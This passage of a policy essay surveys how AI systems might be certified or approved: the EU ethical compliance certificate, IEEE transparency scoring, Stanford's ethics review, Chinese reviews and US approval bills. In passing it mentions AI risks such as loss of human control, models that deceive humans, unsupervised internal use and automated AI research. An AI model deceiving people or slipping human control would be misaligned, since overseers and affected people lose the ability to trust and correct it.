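A voluntary certificate is justified if the buyer cares about what it certifies. But the employer buys the hiring tool, and the applicants it might wrong have no say in the purchase. An employer in a hurry to hire may not pay extra for a tool that treats them fairly. The case for a compulsory certificate rests largely on the need to protect people in the applicants' position. Cihon and colleagues report that companies comply more with compulsory programmes, although some studies find voluntary ones more cost-effective.

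### The European certificate of ethical compliance

The European Parliament made the fullest attempt to write this argument into law. On 20 October 2020 it voted 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask the European Commission for a law on the ethics of AI, according to Parliament's official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, so it attached a draft of the law it wanted. Its legal affairs committee had tabled a version of the draft twelve days earlier, in Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020).

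Under the committee's draft, a national authority would first decide whether a system was high-risk. It would consider the sector, the use, the severity of the possible harm and the developer's own assessment, which would not be binding. An annex listed eight sectors, such as employment, education and healthcare, and fourteen uses, such as recruitment, granting loans and grading students. A system had to match both lists. The hiring tool would qualify because it is used for recruitment in the employment sector. A frontier model would not qualify just for being powerful, because the draft had no category for general-purpose systems.

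The same authority would then assess each high-risk system against the draft's obligations and keep monitoring it. These obligations were much broader than what the FAA checks.

| Criterion | What the draft required of a high-risk system | A question about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People can oversee it fully at any time and can stop it | Can a recruiter overrule a rejection? |
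| Safety and transparency | It is secure, accurate, reproducible and easy to explain, and it tells users that they are dealing with AI | Does the same application get the same rank twice? |
| Non-discrimination | It does not discriminate on grounds such as race, gender, age, disability, education or criminal record, unless a legitimate aim makes this necessary | May it prefer graduates? |
| Social responsibility | It respects workers' rights, promotes good education and digital literacy, and does not widen the gender gap | Does it shortlist fewer women than the employer used to? |
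| Environment | The authority assesses its use of energy and resources, and its waste and carbon emissions | How much electricity does it use? |
| Privacy | Only public authorities may use remote biometric identification in public places, under strict limits | None, unless it identifies people in public |

If the assessment was positive, the authority would have to issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance". Developers and users of systems outside the high-risk category could voluntarily apply for the same certificate, covering all or some of the obligations, but the authority would still have to assess the system first. Each member state would designate an independent public body to do this work, and EU institutions would write binding guidelines on the method so that systems were assessed the same way in every member state.

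It is less clear that this was approval in the strict sense. No article of the committee's draft requires a company to hold the certificate before selling a high-risk system, and none sets a fine. The accompanying motion suggests making the certificate a condition for selling high-risk systems to public bodies, which would be unnecessary if every sale already required one. But a system that failed the assessment would breach the regulation, and member states would have to take "all measures necessary" to enforce the rules. A negative result would probably have stopped a sale, but the draft left member states to work out how.

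The Commission's own proposal, which became the AI Act, did not include the certificate.

### Other designs for a certificate

The European Parliament had been moving in this direction since February 2017, when it adopted a resolution on robotics. It proposed a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users, which were really lists of duties. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that represents employers, unions and other groups, argued that Europe could gain a competitive advantage from responsible AI systems with European certification and labels.

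Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of experts appointed by the federal government, was more selective. In 2019 it sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by how much harm they could do. Systems at the lowest level would need no special rules, and those at the second would face duties such as transparency. From the third level up, a regulator might have to approve the system before use. At the fourth, the regulator could also require a live connection to monitor the system as it ran, and the fifth level meant a full or partial ban. The scheme reserves approval for systems whose possible harm justifies the scrutiny, but somebody has to predict that harm before assigning a level.

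In 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, proposed a voluntary mark called the Turing Certificate, modelled on the Fairtrade label on coffee. According to Cihon and colleagues, the scheme would have covered only low-risk systems, and independent auditors would have examined the company and its development process as well as the finished system. Finkel relied on demand from consumers and governments to persuade companies to join. By 2021 no government had adopted the idea, and nobody had written the standards companies would have to meet.

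In summer 2020, Malta's government launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems in specific uses, with a dedicated regulator and accredited auditors. Applicants had to explain how their system followed Malta's ethical framework. In most cases they also had to build in a safeguard for specified failures and a log of the system's activity, stored in Malta. When Cihon and colleagues reviewed the scheme in 2021, nobody had applied. The scheme was still new, but it shows how a voluntary certificate can have a regulator and published requirements and still have no effect if customers don't ask for it.

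### How one scheme scores transparency

Parliament's draft lists the qualities a system should have but does not say how an assessor would measure them. The engineers' association IEEE has tried to fill that gap with CertifAIEd, a certification scheme with separate sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Its 2022 specification for transparency covers the top layer of the criteria, which has two more detailed layers beneath it.

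The specification breaks transparency into "drivers", which promote it, and "inhibitors", which get in its way. There are six drivers:

- the organisation's governance and good faith
- a clear account of what the system does
- telling people when they are dealing with a machine
- confidence in how the system will behave
- control and feedback for users
- keeping all this up over the system's life

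The inhibitors are fear of legal liability, protection of trade secrets, and behaviour that hides side effects or deceives people. IEEE includes them because companies with good intentions often give in to ordinary pressures. For example, a company may want to explain its hiring tool but change its mind when its lawyers warn that the explanation could be used in court.

Each driver or inhibitor has requirements, most of them mandatory, and a list of acceptable evidence. An assessor scores the evidence from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the evidence meets the requirements, and is usually enough to pass. Before scoring, the assessor judges how much harm the system could do. The riskiest systems must meet every requirement in the suite, while low-risk systems need to meet only the smallest subset.

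Suppose the hiring tool conducts first interviews by text chat, and applicants could easily mistake it for a human recruiter. Three requirements are then mandatory under the third driver, awareness of interaction with AI. An assessor might find the following.

| Requirement | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants know they are dealing with AI | A notice on the first screen, which they must acknowledge | 4 |
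| Applicants can opt out | A phone number for a human interviewer, open in office hours | 3 |
| Applicants can challenge a decision effectively | An email address, but replies take six weeks and the job is filled by then | 2 |

The tool passes if the overall score is the average, which is 3, but fails if it is the lowest score. IEEE bases the overall score on an "aggregate" of the smaller goals, but the specification gives no method for calculating it. Assessors must also report any critical findings on mandatory requirements, and they may disagree about whether the slow replies are critical. Two honest assessors could therefore reach different results, unless the more detailed criteria cover these questions.

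The specification also does not define who counts as the user. If the assessor counts the recruiter, who knows the interviewer is a machine, as the user, the tool could score 5 on awareness while deceiving every applicant.

Still, this improves on a general demand for transparency, because the developer knows what to prepare and a critic can point to the exact requirement that the assessor applied too leniently.

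### Ethics committees for AI research

An ethics committee can also vouch for a system. Its members read the plan, ask questions and try to get the design changed while that is still easy, rather than scoring a finished product against a list. American research ethics committees would struggle to do this for AI because, under federal rules, they are supposed to leave out a study's long-range effects on society.

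Most AI research at Stanford University needed no committee's permission, so the university set up its Ethics and Society Review to fill the gap. Because researchers needed funding, the organisers made the review a condition of grants from the university's main AI institute. With each proposal, researchers submit a short statement on the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles for reducing those risks and show how the project follows them. The organisers added this requirement after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

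At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers never see the ratings. The whole panel discusses the most worrying proposals and decides which researchers must reply before they get a recommendation. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

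One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system on the assumption that a teacher was in the room, to test it on diverse groups of students, and to work with experts on educational inequality. Another team was developing a sensor for stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. After discussion, the team promised to explain the privacy features and why they mattered in every paper it published. This is a weaker safeguard, because an employer could buy the sensor without reading the papers.

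The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every proposal. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised a risk the researchers had not mentioned. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the researchers who led the small projects. Of the 23 who replied, 58% thought the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again, although some would do so only if they had to.

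The 26 new risks are better evidence than the survey. Nobody measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, a third of them did not reply to the survey, and a few had applied to the programme because it included the review. When interviewers asked 16 researchers for details, only four could name a specific part of their project that had changed, though six more expected the review to affect work they had barely begun. The review seems to make researchers think about risks they would otherwise have missed. Nobody knows yet whether it makes the resulting systems less harmful, because the study ended long before most of these projects could have produced a system.

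Stanford has kept the review. Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, several of whom founded the review, drew on five years' experience with it to urge the US National Science Foundation to promote similar reflection in its grants.

### China's compulsory reviews

China has made ethics review compulsory for both companies and universities. The government set out the general approach in 2022 and issued trial measures for science and technology in 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the 2023 measures, which cover technology development as well as scientific research. On 3 April 2026, ten government departments, including the industry ministry, issued separate trial rules for AI.

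China's AI rules require universities, research institutes, healthcare providers and companies to set up systems for ethics compliance, according to MLex's *China rolls out first comprehensive AI ethics framework with review rules* (2026). Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether people can control and trust the system. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that they must look at details such as how the developer selected its training data.

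Most of this review is self-review. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes a system, built since 2023, in which each institution is primarily responsible for reviewing its own work. Under the 2025 draft of the AI rules, an organisation could set up its own committee or hire an outside one, according to CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. A company's own committee is not an external approver, even if it can block a project, because its members work for the people whose project they are judging or depend on them for their positions.

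Riskier work also goes to outside experts for review, under a mechanism that CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) calls strict. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the rules single out systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, mental state or health. The 2023 measures had already required expert review for such systems, and for models able to mobilise public opinion. A frontier model offered as a chatbot could well fall into the second group. The hiring tool probably would not, so a committee chosen by its developer would make the final decision.

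The draft required committees to review approved work again at least once a year, or every six months if it had needed outside experts, and normally to complete emergency reviews within 72 hours, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. It is too early to judge the results. The industry ministry launched a pilot programme for the reviews only on 9 May 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched pilot programme for ethics review* records.

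### Whose ethics?

A body that approves AI systems on ethical grounds has to decide which ethics to apply. The Chinese and European rules both mention fairness and human control. But according to CSET, committees under the Chinese draft also had to confirm that a technology did not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. A researcher in Shanghai and a member of the European Parliament could both call their procedure an ethics review but disagree about whether to approve a model that helps people criticise the government.

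The problem persists within a democracy, even when only one value is at stake. Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a job. Because of unequal schooling, 50 in the first group are qualified and only 20 in the second. The hiring tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so it makes mistakes at the same rate for each. It shortlists 50 people from the first group, 40 of them qualified, and 32 from the second, 16 of them qualified.

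One assessor could call this fair because qualified applicants have the same chance of being shortlisted in either group. Another could object that the tool shortlists half of one group and less than a third of the other. A third could point out that 80% of those shortlisted from one group are qualified, compared with 50% from the other, which will lead employers to distrust the second group. If *b* is the share of a group that is qualified, *s* the share of qualified people the tool shortlists and *f* the share of unqualified people it shortlists, then the qualified share of the shortlist is *bs*/(*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* differs between groups but *s* and *f* are the same, this share also differs, unless the tool never shortlists an unqualified person. Better engineering can reduce the conflict, but as long as the tool is imperfect, someone has to choose which measure of fairness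 takes priority.

Defenders of certification can answer that legislatures make such choices all the time, and that Parliament's vote of 559 to 44 was a public decision rather than a private opinion about morals. Cihon and colleagues concede that some programmes will have to take sides and "cannot please everyone", and recommend that a wide range of people help write the criteria. They also advised IEEE to give separate marks for transparency, accountability and bias, so that buyers could see what the assessor had examined.

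This answer works for a certificate that names its standard. If the certificate states that the tool shortlists qualified applicants from different groups at equal rates, an employer can use that information, and a critic can argue that this is the wrong measure. The answer works less well for a certificate of "ethical compliance", which suggests that the ethical questions have been settled.

### Can anyone check the criteria?

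A stronger form of the objection is that ethics can't be certified at all. A certificate records that a system met fixed criteria on a certain date, but acting ethically often means noticing what the criteria left out. Under Parliament's draft, for example, an assessor can check whether a recruiter is able to overrule the hiring tool, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that the tool "promotes quality education".

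Methods for assessing AI systems were immature when the main certification proposals appeared. In 2021 Cihon and colleagues found that the most developed methods documented training data and models, while researchers were still working on general ways to verify fairness, explainability, safety and security. They suggested revising technical criteria regularly, and perhaps closing a scheme automatically if nobody updated its criteria. IEEE warns that its own certificate cannot cover every eventuality and may fall behind current practice.

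Cihon and colleagues also suggested relying more on things that last, such as ethics training for developers and the organisation's values. A developer who understands the reasons behind a rule may notice a problem that its writers never thought of. But this replaces a question that is hard to test with one that may be harder. They gave certificates for individuals their lowest ratings, because moral character is difficult to examine and technical knowledge goes out of date. One such certificate, from Queen's University in Canada, took two days to earn. They rated certificates for organisations higher, since auditors have long experience of inspecting companies.

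A certifier can reasonably vouch for particular properties of a system and for the way a company works. A certificate can also help people judge whether the system is ethical overall, but it cannot settle that question.

### Certificates for paperwork

Cihon and colleagues identify two ways certification can fail. In symbol-substance decoupling, a company is certified as meeting criteria that it doesn't actually meet, so even sound criteria do little good. In means-ends decoupling, the company meets the criteria but the problem they were meant to solve remains.

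The second failure has several causes. A rule may be too uniform. For example, a requirement to use a particular diverse dataset becomes harmful once a better one exists. A rule can also shift the damage elsewhere, as when a developer meets a performance standard by using much more computing power and therefore more energy. A rigid rule may also stop a company from trying something that would have worked better.

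IEEE's evidence lists show how the first failure could happen. They include logs, audit reports and interviews with staff, but also organisation charts, policy statements and user manuals, which a company can write in a week. Under the lists, a company can use its terms and conditions, which few people read, to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The lists also include the absence of court cases about a product's transparency as evidence that the company does not let fear of liability limit its openness, although there would also be no such cases if applicants never learned that software had rejected them.

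Supporters reply that certification has worked elsewhere. Studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified companies were more likely to have real environmental practices, and that companies with those practices performed better. This is encouraging but isn't proof, because companies that already took the environment seriously may have been more likely to seek certification. Some studies also found that firms with higher revenues followed certification standards more faithfully because they could afford to.

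Cihon and colleagues conclude from this research that assessors should be independent, collect their own evidence and reassess companies regularly. They also say failure should seriously harm a company's reputation or sales, but the assessment shouldn't be so burdensome that good companies stay away. These recommendations are in tension, because an assessor who collects fresh evidence every few months is a burden. A compulsory scheme eases the tension because companies can't opt out, but it imposes the burden on all of them.

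A certifier's funding can also give it a reason to be lenient. Cihon and colleagues saw an obvious temptation in the plans for a Danish label for data security and responsible data use, which was then under development. A single organisation was to write the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits, all funded by fees from the companies it certified. For outside certification of AI systems in general, Cihon and colleagues give two different ratings of how well certificates would match reality. The rating is "high" in their summary table but "medium" in their text, because assessment and enforcement may fall short.

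### Committees that disagree

A committee can avoid some of this because its members can ask questions that are not on any list. But the result may depend on who the members are. Stanford's panellists disagreed about how aggressively to criticise projects, when to recommend rejection, and what counts as an ethical problem. Sociologists, for example, may treat a badly designed study as unethical because it can mislead policymakers, while people in another discipline would see only a bad study. At least one panellist wanted to veto several projects, all of which the panel eventually supported.

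Bernstein and colleagues reply that panellists seemed to agree reasonably well on how worrying a project was, and that past examples and published principles can make their comments more consistent. They had not yet tested whether two groups of panellists would raise the same concerns about the same proposal. Some inconsistency does little harm in an advisory committee, since a researcher who hears about two risks out of three is still better off than one who hears about none. But if the committee can block a product, the company can fairly complain that a different panel would have approved it.

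Most of the researchers interviewed at Stanford nevertheless thought the panel should be able to reject an especially unethical proposal, though five of them wanted it to try hard to fix the project first. Engineers were more hesitant. One feared that a veto would lead to funding being awarded by a weighted score of scientific merit and social good, and another thought that worrying technologies needed research the most.

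A medical researcher questioned how much authority the Stanford panel should have if it wasn't "taking arrows" when a project went wrong. The researcher assumed that a traditional ethics committee would be in serious trouble if it approved too many experiments that turned out to be harmful, whereas nothing would happen to the panel. Certificates raise the same doubt, because IEEE's specification disclaims any warranty of its accuracy or effectiveness, as such documents usually do. An employer who relied on the mark and bought a biased tool would have to seek compensation from someone other than IEEE.

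## The case for approval by a public regulator

Supporters of public approval want a government agency to decide whether an AI system can be released. An agency can block a release, which a voluntary certificate cannot do. It also has to defend its decisions before courts and elected politicians, whereas the people who issue certificates lose little if they are wrong.

### Why developers should have to prove safety first

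A developer knows which dangerous requests its model still answers and which safeguards failed in testing, while outsiders mostly see the finished product. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* how a veto can get that knowledge out of the company. Under what they call "approval regulation," companies must run tests, and the regulator can veto the product based on the results. Each part strengthens the other. The regulator can dictate how companies run the tests because it needs the results to decide, and companies take the tests seriously because they can't sell the product without approval.

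Suppose a developer would release a model once it estimates the chance of serious harm at below 5%, but the regulator requires 1%. The developer's tests so far suggest 3%. Without a regulator, it would stop testing and release the model. The regulator's stricter limit makes it keep testing, which either lowers the estimate or reveals a problem. As Carpenter and Ezell point out, most of the cost of approval therefore comes from the tests, not the agency's decision.

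The developer would also need the regulator's approval for its next product. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich drug company wants the regulator to trust it. A frontier AI developer is in a similar position because it replaces its best model every few months.

Lawsuits give developers a weaker reason to be careful when the possible harm is very large. A developer worth $10 billion might expect to make $500 million from a new model that has a 2% chance of helping someone cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, four times the profit. But the developer can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, and it still expects to come out ahead by releasing the model. A regulator that counted all the damage would refuse approval unless the model was worth at least another $1.5 billion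 to its users.

The burden of proof matters for both the hiring tool and a frontier model, because missing evidence helps a developer who is being sued but hurts one who needs approval. The argument from catastrophic damage does not apply to the hiring tool, because its maker could probably compensate anyone the tool harmed.

### From a power to block to a permit to develop

Proposals for a regulator differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the weaker ones, the developer can go ahead.

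The least demanding proposal would require developers to have their systems tested, but not to pass. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced system. Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, lists a penalty of at least $1 million a day for deploying without complying. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, according to the text on congress.wiki.

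In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would let the government block AI models it judged unsafe and let developers challenge those decisions in federal court, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The bill would cover only the most advanced models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Developers would also owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September they had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government. They also disagreed about who should run the tests.

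Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a similar power in June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft and takes the FAA as his model. Every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI systems
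- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. It could not use this power for any other reason, and there would be safeguards against political favouritism. A government agency could do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. (A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would give the government less freedom to act.)

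Amodei previously thought such rules were premature. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take, so a law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's own models, showed that AI could seriously threaten computer security. His four risks do not include unfairness, so this regulator would not block a frontier model for helping employers discriminate.

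Two older proposals would cover such harms. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the American lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough for complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. Companies could not sell the most opaque and dangerous ones until trials had shown they were safe and effective. The agency could also restrict who used an algorithm it had approved.

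In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale explicitly place the burden of proof on the developer. A high-risk system would be unlawful until its developer had shown a licensing agency that it was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and correctable. The hiring tool would need a licence. In effect, they would take many of the criteria of ethics certification and let the assessor block systems that failed to meet them. The dispute over which measure of fairness to use would then matter more, because the agency's choice would determine which tools employers could buy.

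The AI Now Institute's 2024 study of the FDA draws lessons for regulators but does not propose a complete scheme. One lesson is that approval is valuable partly because it makes companies produce information that would not otherwise exist. Another is that an AI regulator should check both whether a product is safe and whether it works. A hiring tool that ranked applicants at random would be useless, but it might pass a fairness test because it would treat every ethnic group alike.

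In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail for frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. They wanted standards for assessing risk, outside scrutiny of models, and registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. To enforce the standards, they suggested a supervisory authority and possibly licences to deploy or develop frontier models.

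The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, goes furthest. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before development and get the department's final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department would decide what counted as "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology improved. It would also have complete access to developers' data centres and other infrastructure (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

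Some systems could never get a permit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is a lower threshold than the word "superintelligence" suggests. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The six characteristics include the ability to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and employees a ten-year ban from the industry.

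*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that the bill would outlaw models already in use. This seems right given the bill's wording. Its first precursor characteristic is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models could already automate such research. If the department could not lawfully approve existing frontier models, it would be enforcing a ban, even with a permit procedure. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might make approval possible. But it is hard to see how a developer could remove a model's skill at AI research and keep its skill at programming.

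Some people who build these models still support the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Someone who believes that would accept losing today's best models to prevent it.

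Congress had not passed the bill by early December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have a majority, but Wilkins thinks the party's moderates may not support it, and President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could veto it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) and thought some Republicans might accept it.

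| Proposal | Trigger | Test | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | The most advanced capabilities | Not settled | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | The government blocks the release |
| FAA-style regime | Computing power above a threshold | Third-party tests for four risks | The government, using the test results | The government blocks or reverses the release |
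| FDA for algorithms | Design, complexity and potential for harm | Trials of safety and effectiveness | A new federal agency | The company can't sell the algorithm |
| Licences for high-risk AI | A high-risk use, such as hiring | Proof of security, fairness, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability | Licensing agencies | Use without a licence is unlawful |
| Frontier licences | Capabilities that could threaten public safety | Risk assessment and outside scrutiny | A supervisory authority | The developer can't deploy, or perhaps develop, the model |
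| Sanders and Casar bill | "Advanced" AI, as the department defines it | Review of plans, then of the finished system | A new federal department | Prison, industry bans and the "corporate death penalty" |

### Whether the drug model fits frontier AI

Most of these proposals borrow from the FDA or the FAA. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make such approval systems work. They ask what a regulator needs to be able to do before approval can work at all, and take no position on whether approval is the best way to regulate medicines.

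To approve products before release, a regulator must be able to identify the product and its maker. It needs tests that measure the product's risks and a way to know whether companies have carried them out. It must also be able to detect anyone who develops or sells a product without permission. The FDA can do these things partly because other institutions help. For example, companies identify themselves when they patent a molecule, and a secret drug is hard to sell because insurers won't pay for it.

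The first difficulty is that a frontier model, unlike a drug, can change after approval. Every patient who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of people. But a model's developer or a customer can train it further or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either change may give it abilities that the approved version lacked. The regulator would have to decide which changes need fresh approval.

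Responsibility for safety is also divided between the company that develops a model and the company that deploys it. The deployer may make choices that affect safety, such as how to monitor its users, but it often lacks the expertise and inside information to test the model properly. A regulator might therefore have to approve what both companies do.

A deeper problem is that a regulator may be able to list the disasters AI could cause but have no basis for estimating their probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. Drug regulators, by contrast, know that many medicines damage the liver, how to measure the damage, how often it occurs and what it leads to. The list of AI disasters may also be incomplete. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, with the stress tests that financial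 regulators used before the crisis of 2008. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices because their designers had not imagined one.

This undermines the simple rule of refusing a system when its chance of harm is too high, since an approver who can't estimate that chance has no clear threshold for approving it. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the harshest restriction whenever someone can imagine the end of the world. A sensible assessment must also consider how people would respond to the danger.

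A dangerous drug mainly harms the patients who take it, whereas a model that helps to create a disease can harm people who have never used it, even in countries that refused to approve it. The danger may also begin before release, because thieves could copy an unreleased model, while there is little risk that anyone will steal and use a failed drug. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, or for operating the data centres where developers train and store such models.

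Finally, regulators have to check that companies do what they promise. Even the FDA struggles with this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Regulators supervise banks more closely, but they rely on more than 60,000 examiners in the United States and on hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. AI developers share far less, and some may not document their internal tests in detail.

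Carpenter and Ezell would have governments build up to requiring approval. Governments could first require developers to register their models and report accidents, then use what they learned to agree on standard tests. The FDA likewise gained its veto decades after its first powers, as pharmacology and the science of clinical trials improved. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI accidents may leave no chance to learn from them. A government that creates a veto only after seeing evidence of a catastrophe may therefore act too late.

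Amodei's essay partly answers this analysis without mentioning it. He thinks the period of learning has served its purpose, at least for four risks that testers can now describe. A compute threshold roughly defines the product, and so few companies can train frontier models that the regulator can easily identify them. This answers the practical objections better than the deeper one, because a regulator confined to four named risks can't refuse a model over a fifth that nobody has thought of.

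### Models that a release gate misses

A company can use a model for months without releasing it. Its engineers may give the model access to the company's computers and let it write the code for its successor. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, according to Reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A regulator that waited for a public release would review the model only after much of this had happened.

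The drug system does not have this gap to the same extent, because a company needs permission before it first gives a drug to people. The nearest equivalent for AI would be requiring permission before staff first let a new model work unsupervised on the company's own systems. The Sanders and Casar bill comes close, because its ban covers internal as well as external deployment and the new department would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence. Amodei would require developers to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly, but he does not say in his summary whether the government's power over "deployment" would cover a company's own use.

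Developers produce too many internal versions for a regulator to approve each one in practice. A regulator could instead approve the site and its safeguards, as the nuclear regulator does for a reactor, and inspect it without judging each experiment. The government could also be given the power to intervene. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them or shut them down. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the homeland security secretary could order them to do so if a system could cause "catastrophic harm". To use this power, the secretary would need to know what was happening inside the company.

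Downloadable weights cause a different problem, because a regulator can't undo their release after approving it. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Carpenter and Ezell add that the many people and small firms using such a model would be hard to inspect, because they lack the compliance departments that drug companies have.

Supporters can reasonably conclude that open models need stricter approval, not an exemption. Before deciding, the regulator could let testers retrain the model and remove its safeguards, because somebody will do so after release. If the model is safe only with its safeguards in place, the regulator could allow the developer to sell access through its own servers but not offer the model for download. The White House's voluntary scheme leaves out open models. If a compulsory scheme did the same, a developer could avoid approval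 by releasing its model openly.

A regulator would have some power over foreign developers. A Swiss drug company needs FDA approval to sell in the United States, and a law could treat a Chinese AI company the same way. It would be hard for a business to sell an unapproved model to American hospitals or banks in secret. The law could do much less about an American who downloaded a foreign model, and nothing about a criminal who used it from abroad.

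Trump describes AI as a race with China that the United States must win, which makes any delay look dangerous. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek agreements banning superintelligence and to use measures such as export controls to stop other countries from developing it. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

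Carpenter and Ezell offer some evidence that strict rules can spread. European countries long had looser drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American system rather than pulling American standards down, and many observers now consider Europe's rules stricter. Carpenter and Ezell also think secret AI projects might be detected, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it may notice. But drug rules took decades to converge, and training methods that need less computing power would make secret projects easier to hide.

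A regulator's refusal to approve a model can be useful even if a foreign rival releases a similar one six months later. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, for instance, American companies could use those months to repair their systems. The delay helps much less if nobody can prepare for the danger in that time, or if the rival releases its model within weeks.

### What the public wants

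In polls, Americans tend to favour safety checks before AI systems are released. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked registered voters whether AI programs that make important decisions should have to pass a test for bias, security weaknesses and possible breaches of regulations before being put into use. About 81% were in favour, as were roughly three quarters of Republicans. The researchers first gave respondents a briefing and arguments on both sides, so their answers were more considered than those in most polls, but voters who hadn't been briefed might answer differently.

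In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, asked people whether they would rather keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Four in five chose to keep the rules. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who would accept development after approval with people who want a permanent ban.

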